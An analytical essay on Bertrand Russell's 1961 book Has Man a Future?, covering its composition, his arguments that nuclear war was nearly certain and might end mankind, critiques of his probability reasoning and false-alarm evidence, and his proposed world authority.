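# Bertrand Russell's Has Man a Future? (1961) on nuclear war and human extinction

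## The book and the crisis in which it was written

*Has Man a Future?* (1961) is a book on nuclear war by the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was 89 when it was published. Russell argues that sovereign states armed with nuclear weapons will almost certainly fight a nuclear war sooner or later, and that such a war could kill everyone. He thinks the only lasting protection is a world authority, an international body that alone holds the major weapons. Penguin published the book as a 128-page Penguin Special, and Allen and Unwin, Russell's usual publisher, issued a hardback at the same time. Penguin had reprinted the book nine times by 1973.

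Russell opens with a brief natural history of the species and a plea to the Egyptian god Osiris to let it continue. He explains the atom bomb and the H-bomb in chapters 2 and 3, attacks the slogan "liberty or death" as a defence of nuclear war in chapter 4, and recounts what scientists had done to avert such a war in chapter 5. He argues for a world authority in chapter 6 and replies to objections in chapter 7. He then turns to what diplomats might manage sooner: a two-year truce on provocative acts (chapter 8), disarmament (chapter 9) and the settlement of territorial disputes, above all over Germany (chapter 10). In the last chapter he sketches the world that could follow. Nearly twenty pages of the book are reprinted speeches and declarations, several of them his own.

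### From commission to print

Russell recalled in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* (1969) that he agreed the book with Penguin towards the end of March 1961. It would continue his *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959) and expand parts of it. He began at once, but shingles interrupted his work for some weeks, and he wrote much of the book while recovering.

Russell's correspondence supports the date. BRACERS (2004), the catalogue of his letters at McMaster University, lists a letter from Penguin dated 21 March, at the foot of which he noted the terms: 35,000 words, late June, £300 outright, and the title. Yet on 11 June, in a letter listed in BRACERS (2015), he wrote to Stanley Unwin of Allen and Unwin about the 35,000-word commission as if Unwin had not heard of it. He felt he must accept "for public reasons", to spread understanding of nuclear warfare as widely as possible, and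 hoped that Unwin would not be annoyed. The two dates are compatible, since he could have agreed in March and told Unwin in June. But the June letter casts doubt on the *Autobiography*'s account that Penguin had obtained Unwin's agreement at the outset. According to BRACERS, the two firms had still not agreed on the hardback on 27 June.

Russell sent off the typescript around 20 July, and in the last chapter he gives the date of writing as July 1961. But in chapters 8 and 9 he mentions the Soviet decision to resume nuclear tests, which became public only at the end of August. *Russian Nuclear Tests*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper (Tapper and Brusse, 1961), deplored the decision on 2 September. Russell must have added the passages on the tests later, most likely in proof. On 8 September he wrote to Penguin that he expected to be in prison when the proofs needed correcting, and that he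 wanted one change. The revision was light. In chapter 3 he still calls an agreement to end tests possible, and he never mentions the Berlin Wall, which went up on 13 August.

Russell wrote the book in a hurry because of the Berlin crisis, and he wrote that he could not know whether the human race would last long enough for it to appear. The victors of 1945 had divided both Germany and its capital, leaving West Berlin surrounded by communist East Germany. In 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would sign a separate treaty with East Germany and that Western rights in the city would then lapse. The Western powers refused to accept this. They could not defend West Berlin on the ground, so they relied on the threat of nuclear war to protect it. Russell thought Khrushchev's legal claim was indefensible and blamed him most for the crisis. He also faulted the West for never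 finding out whether East Germany would guarantee the city's status in return for diplomatic recognition.

That summer Russell was also a leader of the Committee of 100, which organized mass civil disobedience against nuclear weapons. In September a London court jailed him for a week, along with other members, for inciting the public to join an illegal sit-down in Trafalgar Square. The sit-down, on 17 September, drew far more people than the Committee had prepared for, and Russell regretted that the arrests had left few experienced members to build on its success. In October he was glad to hear that the book would be out the next month, because parts of it were topical.

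### The weapons

The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945 worked by fission, in which atoms of a rare form of uranium, U235, split in a chain reaction and released energy. An H-bomb adds fusion, the joining of light atoms into heavier ones, the process that heats the sun. Russell compares the three stages of the H-bomb he describes to paper, wood and coal in a fire. A charge of U235 goes off first, its heat fuses hydrogen into helium, and the heat of the fusion splits a thick outer shell of ordinary uranium. Most of the energy comes from the shell, so Russell calls the name "H-bomb" a misnomer. The shell also makes the weapon dirty, because its atoms break into lighter ones that are mostly radioactive.

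The United States tested such a bomb at Bikini, an atoll in the Pacific, on 1 March 1954. Russell gives estimates of its yield from 15 to 22 million tons of TNT. The philosopher Douglas Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, puts it at 15 million, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The wind shifted, and radioactive dust fell on more than 1,500 square miles of ocean and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, well outside the declared danger zone. The whole crew fell ill and one man died. This was how the public learned of fall-out, the radioactive material that an explosion throws into the air and that later settles. Close to the target, it can kill within weeks. Finer particles drift round the world and descend slowly, and Russell lists bone cancer, leukaemia and damage to the germ cells among their effects.

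Russell also calls the Bikini bomb the deadliest weapon that either side yet possessed, which was true in July. But on 30 October, just before the book appeared, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb whose yield was nearer to 60 than to 50 million tons, according to seismic readings reported in The Spectator's *Portrait of the Week*.

Instant retaliation is the policy of launching a nuclear counter-attack as soon as warning systems report an attack. The military reasoning was that a surprise strike could cripple the victim's forces, so the victim had to act before the bombs landed. American bomber crews trained to be in the air within two minutes of an alert. Russell reckoned that Britain would have four minutes' notice of an attack and America perhaps twenty-five, which left little time to check whether the radar warning was false. Much of his argument that war was coming depends on this short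 warning time.

### Sixteen years of warnings

Russell took up the subject of nuclear war almost as soon as atomic bombs existed. In a speech to the House of Lords on 28 November 1945, which he reprints in full in chapter 2, he predicted that atomic bombs would quickly become cheaper and more destructive, that a fusion weapon would follow, and that the Russians would have bombs within a few years. Lackey points out how unusual this was. The American general Leslie Groves had forecast no Soviet bomb before 1965, if ever. Russell told the Lords that paper bans on the weapon would be useless, because a country in a serious war would lose more by obeying them than by breaking them. He thought the bomb should belong to an international body strong enough to fight a great power.

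Lackey is disappointed with the speech as a moral document, and adds that he has found no moral criticism of the Hiroshima bombing anywhere in Russell's work. But this book does contain some, since directly after the reprinted speech Russell remarks that the American government "could not deny itself the pleasure of exhibiting its new powers of wholesale slaughter".

The following year he welcomed the Baruch Plan, the American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. The authority would have a monopoly on mining uranium and thorium, own the materials and run the plants, and the United States would share what it knew. The Soviet government refused. Russell's judgment of the plan varies within the book. In chapter 2 he credits it with great merits and considerable generosity, and explains the refusal by Soviet fear of being outvoted in the United Nations. In chapter 9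 he says that the Americans took an admirable draft and added terms that they hoped would make Russia reject it. In 1969 Russell thought less of American motives than he had at the time, but still wished that the Russians had accepted.

Stalin's death in 1953 and the Bikini test a year later changed Russell's politics. He came to think that the danger of war lay more with the United States and less with the Soviet Union. Bikini also led him to speak of human extinction. Earlier, in the House of Lords, he had said in passing that man might "drop out", but the outcome he described was collapse, with a few survivors in remote districts who had lost all the traditions of civilization. When a reviewer in the weekly *Tribune* complained mildly that *Has Man a Future?* was narrow, Russell replied, in a letter listed in BRACERS, that he used to deal with wide social questions until Bikini persuaded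 him that there was no time. He argued that if a man is dropping lighted matches on heaps of TNT, stopping him has to come first.

Russell made the new case in "Man's Peril", a BBC talk of December 1954, then turned it into a statement for eminent scientists to sign. Albert Einstein signed it in the last days of his life. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which takes up several pages of chapter 5, warns that fighting with H-bombs could well "put an end to the human race". Its signatories also held that war itself had to be abolished, since both sides would start making the bombs again once a war began, even if they had been banned. Russell wanted both Communist and non-Communist signatories, and nearly lost the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who withdrew shortly before the launch. An emissary from Paris settled the matter after midnight, on the eve of the press conference of 9 July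 1955. Joliot-Curie's reservations went into footnotes, one of which narrows the renunciation of war to war "as a means of settling differences between States".

At a conference in London that August, Russell moved a resolution that nuclear weapons would certainly be used in a future world war and threatened civilized life "and possibly even" mankind. To reach agreement across the blocs, the delegates weakened the wording after discussion with the Soviet scientists. The version they unanimously adopted says that the weapons "may be used" and threaten "immeasurable suffering and destruction", but does not mention extinction. Russell prints both texts and praises the unanimity without remarking on the changes.

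The Manifesto's call for a meeting of scientists led to the Pugwash conferences, named after the Nova Scotia village where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton lent his estate for the first in 1957. There had been six by the time Russell wrote. The third, in 1958, produced the Vienna Declaration, with only one participant, an American, abstaining. In it, the scientists warned that nobody can destroy the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons, and that a major industrial power at war could begin stockpiling them again in less than a year. Russell relies on this point whenever he argues that disarmament alone is not enough.

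*Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* followed in 1959. Lackey sums up its thesis as saying that nuclear war can achieve no policy goal. Its proposals included an end to nuclear tests, a committee of conciliation, a demilitarized zone in central Europe and the unilateral nuclear disarmament of Britain. Russell repeats most of this in *Has Man a Future?*, where he sets out a constitution for the world authority and devotes a chapter to the Berlin crisis.

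### Did Russell call for preventive war?

On 20 October 1945, five weeks before the Lords speech, Russell published an article in the magazine *Cavalcade* proposing a confederation of nations with control over armaments. He wrote that if the Soviet Union still refused to join after being given time to reflect, war would be justified and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that a Western alliance should offer Russia membership on the alliance's terms and say "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He was inclined to think Russia would give way.

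In *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (1994), the philosopher Ray Perkins distinguishes three positions that might count as advocating preventive war: wanting war at once whatever the Soviets did, wanting to threaten war in the belief that they would yield, and wanting to threaten it in the belief that they would not. He finds no case of Russell urging war unconditionally. In a letter of September 1945, Russell wrote that only an American war on Russia could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. From 1945 to 1947 he publicly favoured a threat that he expected to work. By March 1948, after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia, he still wanted the threat but offered no opinion on how the Soviets would respond. Two months later he wrote privately to Walter Marseille, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." Perkins, who mostly defends Russell, calls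 that position morally offensive.

Lackey gives these distinctions less weight. He thinks that because the ultimatum required the Soviet Union to give up its sovereignty, a conditional call for war hardly differed from an unconditional one. Perkins answers that the demand covered only the right to arm and make war, and that the Soviets could have kept their own form of government. This is a fair reading of Russell, but it probably would not have reassured Stalin. Lackey's other objection is harder to answer. The American stockpile grew from two atomic bombs in 1945 to only thirteen in 1947 and at most fifty in 1948. A 1949 report concluded that even a hundred accurate hits would not stop the Red Army from moving west. If Moscow had refused the ultimatum, the result would have been a massacre of Russian civilians and a Soviet occupation of western Europe. The size of the stockpile was a close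 secret, but Russell was still risking a great deal on a short war without knowing whether anyone could win one.

Russell later made matters worse by giving conflicting accounts. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". When Marseille published the letter a year later, Russell said that he had forgotten the matter. Perkins shows that he cannot have forgotten it entirely, because his 1953 denial cited an earlier letter to the press in which he admitted that he had once hoped to move the Russians "by threats". Perkins suspects that Russell blurred the record to draw attention away from the Marseille letter. Russell was franker in a 1959 BBC interview, where he said that it was "entirely true" that he had advocated preventive war and that he did not repent of it. He added that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff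 called". That remark weakens Perkins's defence, because Russell was ready to fight a war even if his optimism about Soviet behaviour made him think one less likely.

In *Has Man a Future?* Russell discusses his earlier views only in reply to an attack. A US Senate subcommittee, reporting on Pugwash, had pointed out that his views differed between 1948 and 1959, and that he had aged from 76 to 87. Russell replies that, besides his "descent towards senility", the balance of weapons had changed, since in 1948 only America had the atom bomb and by 1959 both America and Russia had the H-bomb. This is a sound reason for changing his mind, because someone who judges policies by their results can favour a threat when one side might win and oppose it when neither can. But Russell does not say what his 1948 views were. He comes closest in chapter 6, where he remarks that until both sides had the H-bomb,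 a victor might have imposed a world government by nuclear war. He says he sees nothing to withdraw in the Lords speech, and he does not mention the *Cavalcade* article.

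## Russell's case that nuclear war would come and could end mankind

Russell claims that nuclear war is almost certain under international anarchy, his name for a world of armed sovereign states with no power above them, and that such a war could kill everyone. He often treats these claims as one, though the second doesn't follow from the first. In chapter 9, for example, he warns that bombers sent off in error might not get the message recalling them, in which case "the human race perishes". But if the chance of war were 1% a year, and 10% of such wars would kill everyone, the yearly chance of extinction would be only 0.1%.

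### Why Russell expected war

Russell makes the first claim most carefully in chapter 6, where he sets no date. He allows that "scientific man", meaning humanity while it still has modern technology, might survive periods of great danger by luck, but says that luck cannot last for ever. He gives his reasons in chapters 3 and 9.

For Russell, the main danger is accident. If one side mistook a false alarm for an attack, its instant "retaliation" would look to the other side like unprovoked aggression, and a war that neither government wanted would begin. Russell takes further dangers from Seymour Melman, the American editor of *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958). Tens of thousands of weapons require even more people to handle them, any of whom might be psychotic or briefly lose control. Melman also saw that once many countries had the bomb, someone could destroy a city without being identified,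 and deterrence would not work against such an attacker.

Russell gives little thought to how missile submarines were already weakening the military case for instant retaliation. They could survive a surprise attack, so a country that had them could wait before retaliating. He mentions the Polaris submarines only because they complicate inspection and make closing launching sites less useful. Governments did not conclude that they could wait, either. The physicist David Wright (2015) points out in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the United States still kept its land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes, even though its submarines could retaliate after an attack.

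Russell's next reason is the spread of nuclear weapons. He counts the pairs of nuclear powers that might quarrel. With *n* powers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers make one pair, four make six and six make fifteen. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025*, count nine nuclear-armed states, which makes 36 pairs, compared with six in 1961, when there were four such states including France.

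Russell's arithmetic is right, but the number of pairs of nuclear powers is a poor measure of danger. Some pairs, such as Britain and France or Israel and North Korea, are unlikely to go to war. Russell also assumes that alliances would turn any quarrel between two nuclear powers into a world war, but the fighting between the Soviet Union and China on their border in 1969 did not spread, nor did the fighting between India and Pakistan in Kashmir in 1999. New nuclear powers add to the risk, but how much depends on which states they are.

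More nuclear powers also mean a greater chance that one of them will have a reckless or insane ruler. Russell notes that a madman had recently governed a great power, and thinks that Hitler in his last days would have preferred the end of mankind to surrender. This argument is stronger than the one based on the number of pairs of nuclear powers, because deterrence relies on rulers who care what happens to their own countries.

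### How small risks build up

Russell writes that a mistaken first strike is not very likely on any one day, but that each day the same likelihood "is added", until it becomes almost a certainty. Probabilities do not add up like this. At 1% a year, adding would give 100% after 100 years and an impossible 150% after 150. If the chance of war each year is *p*, the chance of avoiding war is 1 − *p* in one year and (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> over *n* years. The chance of at least one war is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At 1% a year, this gives 9.6% over 10 years, 48% over 65 and 63% over 100. War still becomes almost certain eventually, as Russell concludes, but at this rate the chance takes about 300 years to pass 95%.

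Matthew Rendall (2022) restates the argument in modern terms in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*. Any event with a fixed yearly chance above zero is all but inevitable, given enough time. This holds even if people cause the risk and partly control it. We can be confident that a city with ten murders a year will have another within the decade, although every murder is somebody's choice. Rendall thinks the yearly risk of nuclear war is probably closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million.

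Other estimates are similar, though they rest on rough methods. The engineer Martin Hellman puts the risk that deterrence will fail at about 1% a year. The Federation of American Scientists reaches the same figure in *Acceptable nuclear risks* by ruling out ten years as too short an estimate of how long deterrence will last and 1,000 years as too long, which leaves 100. The research group Rethink Priorities averages several approaches and gets 1.1% a year for any nuclear war, but 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia, the closest to the war Russell had in mind. According to *Time to nuclear Armageddon*, published estimates range from one in a million to 7%.

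| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 65 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 4% | 22% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 48% | 63% |
| 7% | 52% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 21% | 90% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

All these calculations assume that the yearly risk stays the same. Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, worked out what happens if it does not. If the risk falls by a constant proportion every year, the total chance of war never reaches 100%. For example, if the risk starts at 1% and drops each year by a twentieth of its current level, the chance that war ever comes is about 18%. But if the yearly improvement itself shrinks at a constant rate, war again becomes certain in the end, even though the risk keeps falling. Russell's "sooner or later" therefore fails only if governments keep cutting the risk at a steady pace.

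Some strategists think that fear of the weapons already keeps the risk close to zero. John Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, quotes Robert Art and Kenneth Waltz, who called the probability of war between America and Russia "practically nil" because of each side's military planning and the fear of escalation. Even Linus Pauling, the chemist whose warning about cobalt bombs Russell uses in chapter 6, said in his 1963 Nobel lecture, *Science and Peace*, that he believed there would never again be a great world war, and gave the weapons themselves as the reason. Fear of the weapons is a good reason to doubt that a government would choose nuclear war as a policy, but it is a weaker answer to Russell's main worry, which was a war that nobody chose.

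It is not clear that the risk is falling now. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the statement accompanying the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' Doomsday Clock, describes Russia, China and the United States as increasingly aggressive and nationalistic. The Clock reflects a board's judgment, not a measured probability, but nobody can point to a steady yearly decline in risk that would defeat Russell's argument.

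### The ten-year forecast

Russell sets a date for nuclear war in chapter 9, relying on a prediction by the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow. Snow had said it was certain that within ten years at most "some of those bombs are going off". Russell sees no reason to think Snow wrong, and concludes that H-bombs will be hurled against Russia and against the West in the next ten years. This is a much bigger claim than Snow's, which would have been correct if there had been a single accident or a few bombs had been used in a local war. Snow's prediction also assumed that the powers would fail to agree on limiting nuclear arms, and it referred to bombs that China and several other states would have acquired by then.

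Rendall offers some support for the step from a few bombs to a full-scale war. Rendall argues that the next use of nuclear weapons may well be small, but that states are no more likely to keep every nuclear conflict small for the rest of history than to avoid such conflicts. But this argument concerns the very long run, and Russell was writing about the 1960s.

Snow's certainty is inconsistent with what followed. Even if "certainty" meant only a 90% chance in ten years, it implies a risk of about 21% a year, which would make the chance of avoiding nuclear war from 1961 to 2026 about one in three million. Similar forecasts continued after the Cold War. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, quotes a hearing in which the physicist Richard Garwin, with terrorism in mind, put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the following year at 20%. The blogger pointed out that 20% a year compounds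 to nearly 90% over ten years, and thought the true figure was about ten times lower. No such explosion has happened since.

In *Bertrand Russell, 'Has Man a Future?'*, a review of a new edition for *Peace News*, Trevor Curnow (2002) concludes that Russell "was wrong", because nothing radical was done and the war did not come. Kennedy and Khrushchev, whose sanity Russell had doubted, were sane enough to get out of the Cuban missile crisis a year after the book appeared. Curnow adds that they had caused the crisis themselves, so Russell was not far wrong about them, and that the nuclear powers went on to build more warheads and more destructive ones.

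He also says, mistakenly, that more countries became nuclear powers than Russell anticipated. Russell expected "a very great many Powers" to have the weapons in the end. He was right to name China and Israel, but wrong to call it certain that the United Arab Republic, as Egypt was then known, would follow Israel. UnHerd (2021), discussing a similar prediction Russell made in 1950, is more accurate in suggesting that the weapons spread less than people had feared, because a useful arsenal also needs launch systems and most countries do not think it worth the trouble.

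Russell's defenders can reply that he said war would come "unless policies are changed", and that some policies did change. The three main nuclear powers stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1963 and signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. Russell had asked for an end to tests and a halt to the spread. But he regarded anything short of nuclear disarmament as a palliative, so the long peace that followed hardly supports his view.

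A better reply is that the world has been lucky. Rendall compares the years since 1945 to a safe flight. Passengers credit the pilot and the engineers, and they are mostly right, but some planes do crash, and a safe landing always owes something to chance. Carl Lundgren tried to measure the role of chance by looking at three routes to nuclear war: a crisis, a false alarm or misperception, and a conventional war that escalates. He found that the expected probability of nuclear war over 66 years of the nuclear age was above 50%, or roughly 1% a year.

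The 65 years without nuclear war are not enough to settle whether Lundgren is right. The chance of such a run is 52% if the yearly risk is 1%, and 94% if it is 0.1%. Since the run is unsurprising at either rate, it is little evidence for one over the other. It does rule out a yearly risk of 21%, and very nearly rules out 7%.

A more curious reply is that some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them. If a war had killed everyone in 1970, no reviewer would have been around in 2002 to say that Russell was right. Survivors will always find that humanity has survived, whatever the odds were. But this reply helps Russell only with wars that kill everyone. Most of the wars he describes would leave survivors, as would the explosions that Snow predicted. People could easily have been alive today after such a war, so the fact that none has happened counts against the higher estimates.

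### Geese, the moon and other false alarms

Russell's evidence for accidental war is a few false alarms. In chapter 9 he says that the radar station at Thule in Greenland had several times given warning because of a flight of geese. He says it once mistook the moon for a Russian attack, and that only an iceberg that happened to break communications prevented retaliation. He adds that the bombers set off on all these occasions.

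Histories of the incident confirm the moon's role but little else. Wright dates it to 5 October 1960, when the new radar at Thule sent NORAD, the North American air defence command, a warning of a massive Soviet attack with a stated certainty of 99.9%. The radar had detected the rising moon. Wright notes that in some accounts the officers calmly checked the system, while others describe "a sense of panic". He mentions neither an iceberg nor any bombers in the air. Scripps News, in *That One Time The Moon Nearly Sparked Nuclear War*, reports that NORAD had to confirm the alerts before it contacted President Eisenhower. In *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular retelling by Today I Found Out, a commander named Slemon calls off the alert because he reasons that the Soviets would not strike their own leader, Khrushchev, who was in New York that week.

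The account closest to Russell's is in *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*, a chronology by the Danish peace organization Det danske Fredsakademi. According to a book it quotes, crews scrambled aircraft and fuelled missiles, and twenty minutes passed before anyone understood the mistake. But the book calls the radar White Alice, which was a communications network in Alaska, so the book is not a reliable source.

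Russell also wrongly feared that bombers, once launched, would go on to attack if the message recalling them failed to arrive. Under the American "fail-safe" procedure, which was public knowledge by 1958, bombers launched on a warning turned back at a set point unless they received an order to go on, so a breakdown in communications would have led them to turn back.

Even so, Russell was right about the general danger, and later false alarms were more serious than a flight of geese. On 9 November 1979 NORAD reported a Soviet missile attack, and someone woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the American national security adviser, with the news. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, he was about to call President Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. Wright traces it to a training tape and also lists failures of a computer chip in 1980. In 1983 a Soviet officer,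 Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was an error.

One can read these cases as proof that the checks work, since people caught every error, or that the system depends on people guessing correctly under pressure. Wright's account of the moon partly supports both readings. Engineers fixed the fault within a few weeks, and it never came back. But no one had considered the moon when designing the radar, and they found the fault only by running the system in real operation. Wright expects China to meet surprises too as it builds a warning system. Missiles also cannot turn back once launched, so the "fail-safe" procedure that protected the world from the bombers Russell discussed no longer covers much of the danger.

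### Would a nuclear war kill everyone?

Russell is inconsistent about what a nuclear war would do. In chapter 4 he says that nobody knows the outcome and lists three possibilities: the end of the species, a few scattered bands of plunderers, or, at best, harsh despotisms that ration every necessity. In chapter 3 he jokes, at the expense of the "free world", that the South African government might inherit the world because fall-out tends not to cross the Equator. He repeats the point seriously in chapter 6, where he imagines an alliance of South Africa and Australia ruling what remains, but he thinks it much more likely that civilized life would become impossible in neutral countries too. In chapters 9 and 10 he writes flatly that the human race will perish.

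The death tolls Russell quotes fall short of extinction. A Pentagon report of 1958 estimated that a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact would kill 160 million Americans, 200 million Russians and everyone in Britain and western Europe. That was less than a third of the world's population of about three billion. The Vienna Declaration, which scientists signed the same year, predicted "many millions" of deaths from radiation, including in countries that took no part in the war, but it did not predict that everyone would die.

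Herman Kahn, the American strategist who wrote *On Thermonuclear War*, argued that deep shelters could save a large part of the population, and wanted the United States to spend thirty billion dollars on civil defence. Russell says that Kahn's reasons "do not bear examination", but he does not discuss them. He replies that food and water would be poisoned, that there would be no transport, few doctors and no hospitals, and that many survivors would have gone mad. He asks whether people who came out of the shelters into a dead country would have the energy to rebuild it. This is a fair challenge to Kahn's hopes of recovery, and Kahn himself conceded that the best outcome would be "disaster socialism". But it does not show that mankind would die out, because Russell is describing what survivors would face.

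Russell's best argument for extinction concerns weapons that states might build later. He argues that if rival states go on improving their weapons, one of them will eventually be able to kill everyone. Kahn had discussed a Doomsday Machine, a device that could do this at once, and had said that he could almost certainly invent one, though he saw no point in doing so. In chapter 3 Russell writes as if nobody yet knew how to make such a machine, but in chapter 6 he says it "could already be constructed". The cheapest version is the cobalt bomb, an H-bomb with an outer shell of cobalt instead of the usual uranium. The explosion would produce a slowly decaying radioactive form of cobalt, and enough such bombs would kill everyone in the world within a few years. Russell quotes Pauling's estimate that enough of them would cost six billion dollars, a twentieth of what the world spent on arms each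 year.

The price shows that a government could afford the bombs, but not that any government would want them. A state that used them would kill its own people along with everyone else's, and no state is known to have built such an arsenal. Russell's answer is that a fanatic facing defeat might use them, and the example of Hitler makes this hard to dismiss. But someone would have to build the bombs years before the defeat, when the rulers still had something to lose. Russell gives no reason to expect that, beyond saying that the governments of his day would be "not unlikely" to use some such method.

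Since Russell wrote, scientists have found another way a nuclear war could kill people far from the fighting. Smoke from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, spread round the world and dim the sun for years, an effect that researchers in the 1980s named nuclear winter. Crops would fail in both hemispheres, so the Equator would offer less protection than Russell supposed. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the air could kill more than five billion people, most of them by famine.

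The soot would also damage the ozone layer and let through more ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses earlier climate simulations to estimate the extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. Even a war between India and Pakistan that produced 5 million tonnes of soot would cause thousands of these deaths. Famine would kill many more people, but many of the skin cancer deaths would be in countries that had stayed out of the war, and Russell insisted in chapter 4 that nobody has the right to inflict death on neutrals.

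Researchers still disagree about how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise, but even the highest estimates of deaths stop short of extinction. *Time to nuclear Armageddon* reports that Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear planner, wrote in 2017 that a nuclear winter would starve 98% of humanity. At today's population, that would leave about 160 million people. They might lose their governments, their industry and most of their knowledge, and some later disaster might kill them too. In the models, the result would be a collapse similar in scale to Russell's second possibility, but with far more survivors than a few scattered bands.

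Russell came close to admitting that he had overstated his case. In July 1962 a reader named David Pleas sent him a list of criticisms of the book. Russell (1962) replied that it would be foolish to deny that there might be "examples of hyperbole or exaggeration" in it, and even some unsupported assumptions. He called most of the criticisms "trivial in the extreme" and declined to answer them one by one, so he never said which passages he would have toned down. The first to tone down would be his unqualified statements that the human race will perish.

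## Russell's case for a world authority, and the case against it

Russell's remedy does not depend on his claim that a nuclear war would kill everyone. In chapter 6 Russell asks what scientific man needs in order to last, and a war that wrecked civilization but left survivors would be failure enough. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons.
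2. If states disarmed and then fought a major war, both sides would make the weapons again, along with any worse ones they had thought of in the meantime.
3. As long as separate states or alliances command their own armed forces, a major war will come sooner or later.
4. Only a body with irresistible force can stop states from going to war.

He concludes that scientific man cannot survive for long unless a single authority holds all the major weapons.

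The first two premises, which Russell shared with the Vienna Declaration, are hard to dispute. The last is weaker because it leaves out the possibility that states might restrain one another. The argument also shows at most that a world authority is necessary, not that it would be enough, since it could break up in a civil war and the rebels would know how to make bombs too. Russell says that the authority could "wipe out any rebellion within a few days" with little damage except to the rebels. That is believable for a small country, but much less so for the United States or China.

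Russell took the core of this argument from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who held that people without a government live in a war of all against all. Lippincott, in *Russell's leviathan*, quotes Russell's 1945 remark that every valid argument Hobbes gives for government is also valid for international government. Russell also quotes Harold Macmillan, the prime minister in 1961, who had reached a similar conclusion and told the Commons in 1955 that something like world government was in the long run "the only way out for mankind".

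### The constitution

Under Russell's constitution, every nation would give up its nuclear weapons and cut its forces to what it needed for internal police work. The world authority would recruit soldiers in every country, make whatever weapons it needed and inspect for hidden ones. Russell worried most that national contingents in its army might obey their own governments in a crisis. He therefore wanted every fairly large unit to mix nationalities, and senior commanders to come from small countries with no hope of ruling the world. Lippincott relates that Russell had already warned in 1916 that a league relying on national contingents would be another "Holy Alliance", like the pact conservative monarchs formed after Napoleon's defeat.

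The world legislature would represent nine regional federations in proportion to their population:

- China
- India and Ceylon
- Japan and Indonesia
- the Muslim countries from Pakistan to Morocco
- equatorial Africa
- the Soviet Union and its satellites
- western Europe with Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand
- the United States and Canada
- Latin America

Russell admits that he does not know which federations should include Yugoslavia, Israel, South Africa and Korea. Anta (2022), in *Bertrand Russell*, traces the design to a 1943 plan by Ely Culbertson, better known as a bridge expert. A version that Russell published in 1955 had eight federations, including the British Commonwealth, and left out Africa because European empires still ruled so much of it.

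Russell wanted the federations to be roughly equal in population, but those on his list are not. In 1961 China had about 660 million people, while the United States and Canada together had about 200 million. North America would have had about one vote in fifteen, and the Soviet Union and its satellites about one in ten. Russell thought the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan because it feared being outvoted, yet he does not say why either superpower would accept these terms.

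No treaty would be valid until the legislature confirmed it, and the legislature could also revise old treaties. An executive responsible to the legislature would identify breaches of the constitution and punish them. Russell wanted an international court with as much authority as national courts have, and a criminal law for people whose crimes had been popular in their own countries. He thought some of the Nazis condemned at Nuremberg deserved punishment, but that it was impossible to feel that sentences were just when they depended on victory in war.

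In principle, nations would keep their autonomy in everything except war and peace, but Russell's economic proposals would extend the authority's powers well beyond that. He wanted it to work to raise poor countries to the standard of living of the richest Western ones, because inequality makes poor countries envious and rich ones fearful. In chapter 11 he adds that the authority should own oil, uranium and other essential raw materials, and distribute them according to justice and each nation's aptitude for using them. Countries that lived by selling oil would have lost their main asset to a legislature in which they were a minority. Russell calls this transfer harder than raising living standards, but he does not discuss how to persuade those countries to accept it.

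### The first steps

Russell did not expect governments to adopt any of this soon. In chapter 8 he proposed that they begin by signing a solemn declaration, with the United States, the Soviet Union and as many other powers as possible taking part. The signatories would state that nuclear war would be an utter disaster for everyone, including neutral countries, and would achieve nothing that anyone could want. He hoped that neutral countries would take the lead, and thought that neither side could bear the public condemnation that would follow if it refused to sign.

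The two sides would then observe a two-year moratorium on provocative acts, such as Soviet interference with West Berlin or American intervention in Cuba. United Nations observers would decide which acts were provocative. Meanwhile, a Conciliation Committee of four Western, four Eastern and four neutral members would look for settlements to the main disputes. It could not impose them, but when its members disagreed it would publish both opinions with the reasons. Its proposals as a whole were to give neither side a net gain, since the loser would otherwise reject them.

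The neutral members would hold the balance of power, and Russell hoped each bloc would moderate its demands to win them over. This is largely why he wanted Britain to leave NATO. He thought Britain could do more for peace leading a neutral bloc than as an American ally, and added that neutrality would make it more likely that some Britons would survive a war.

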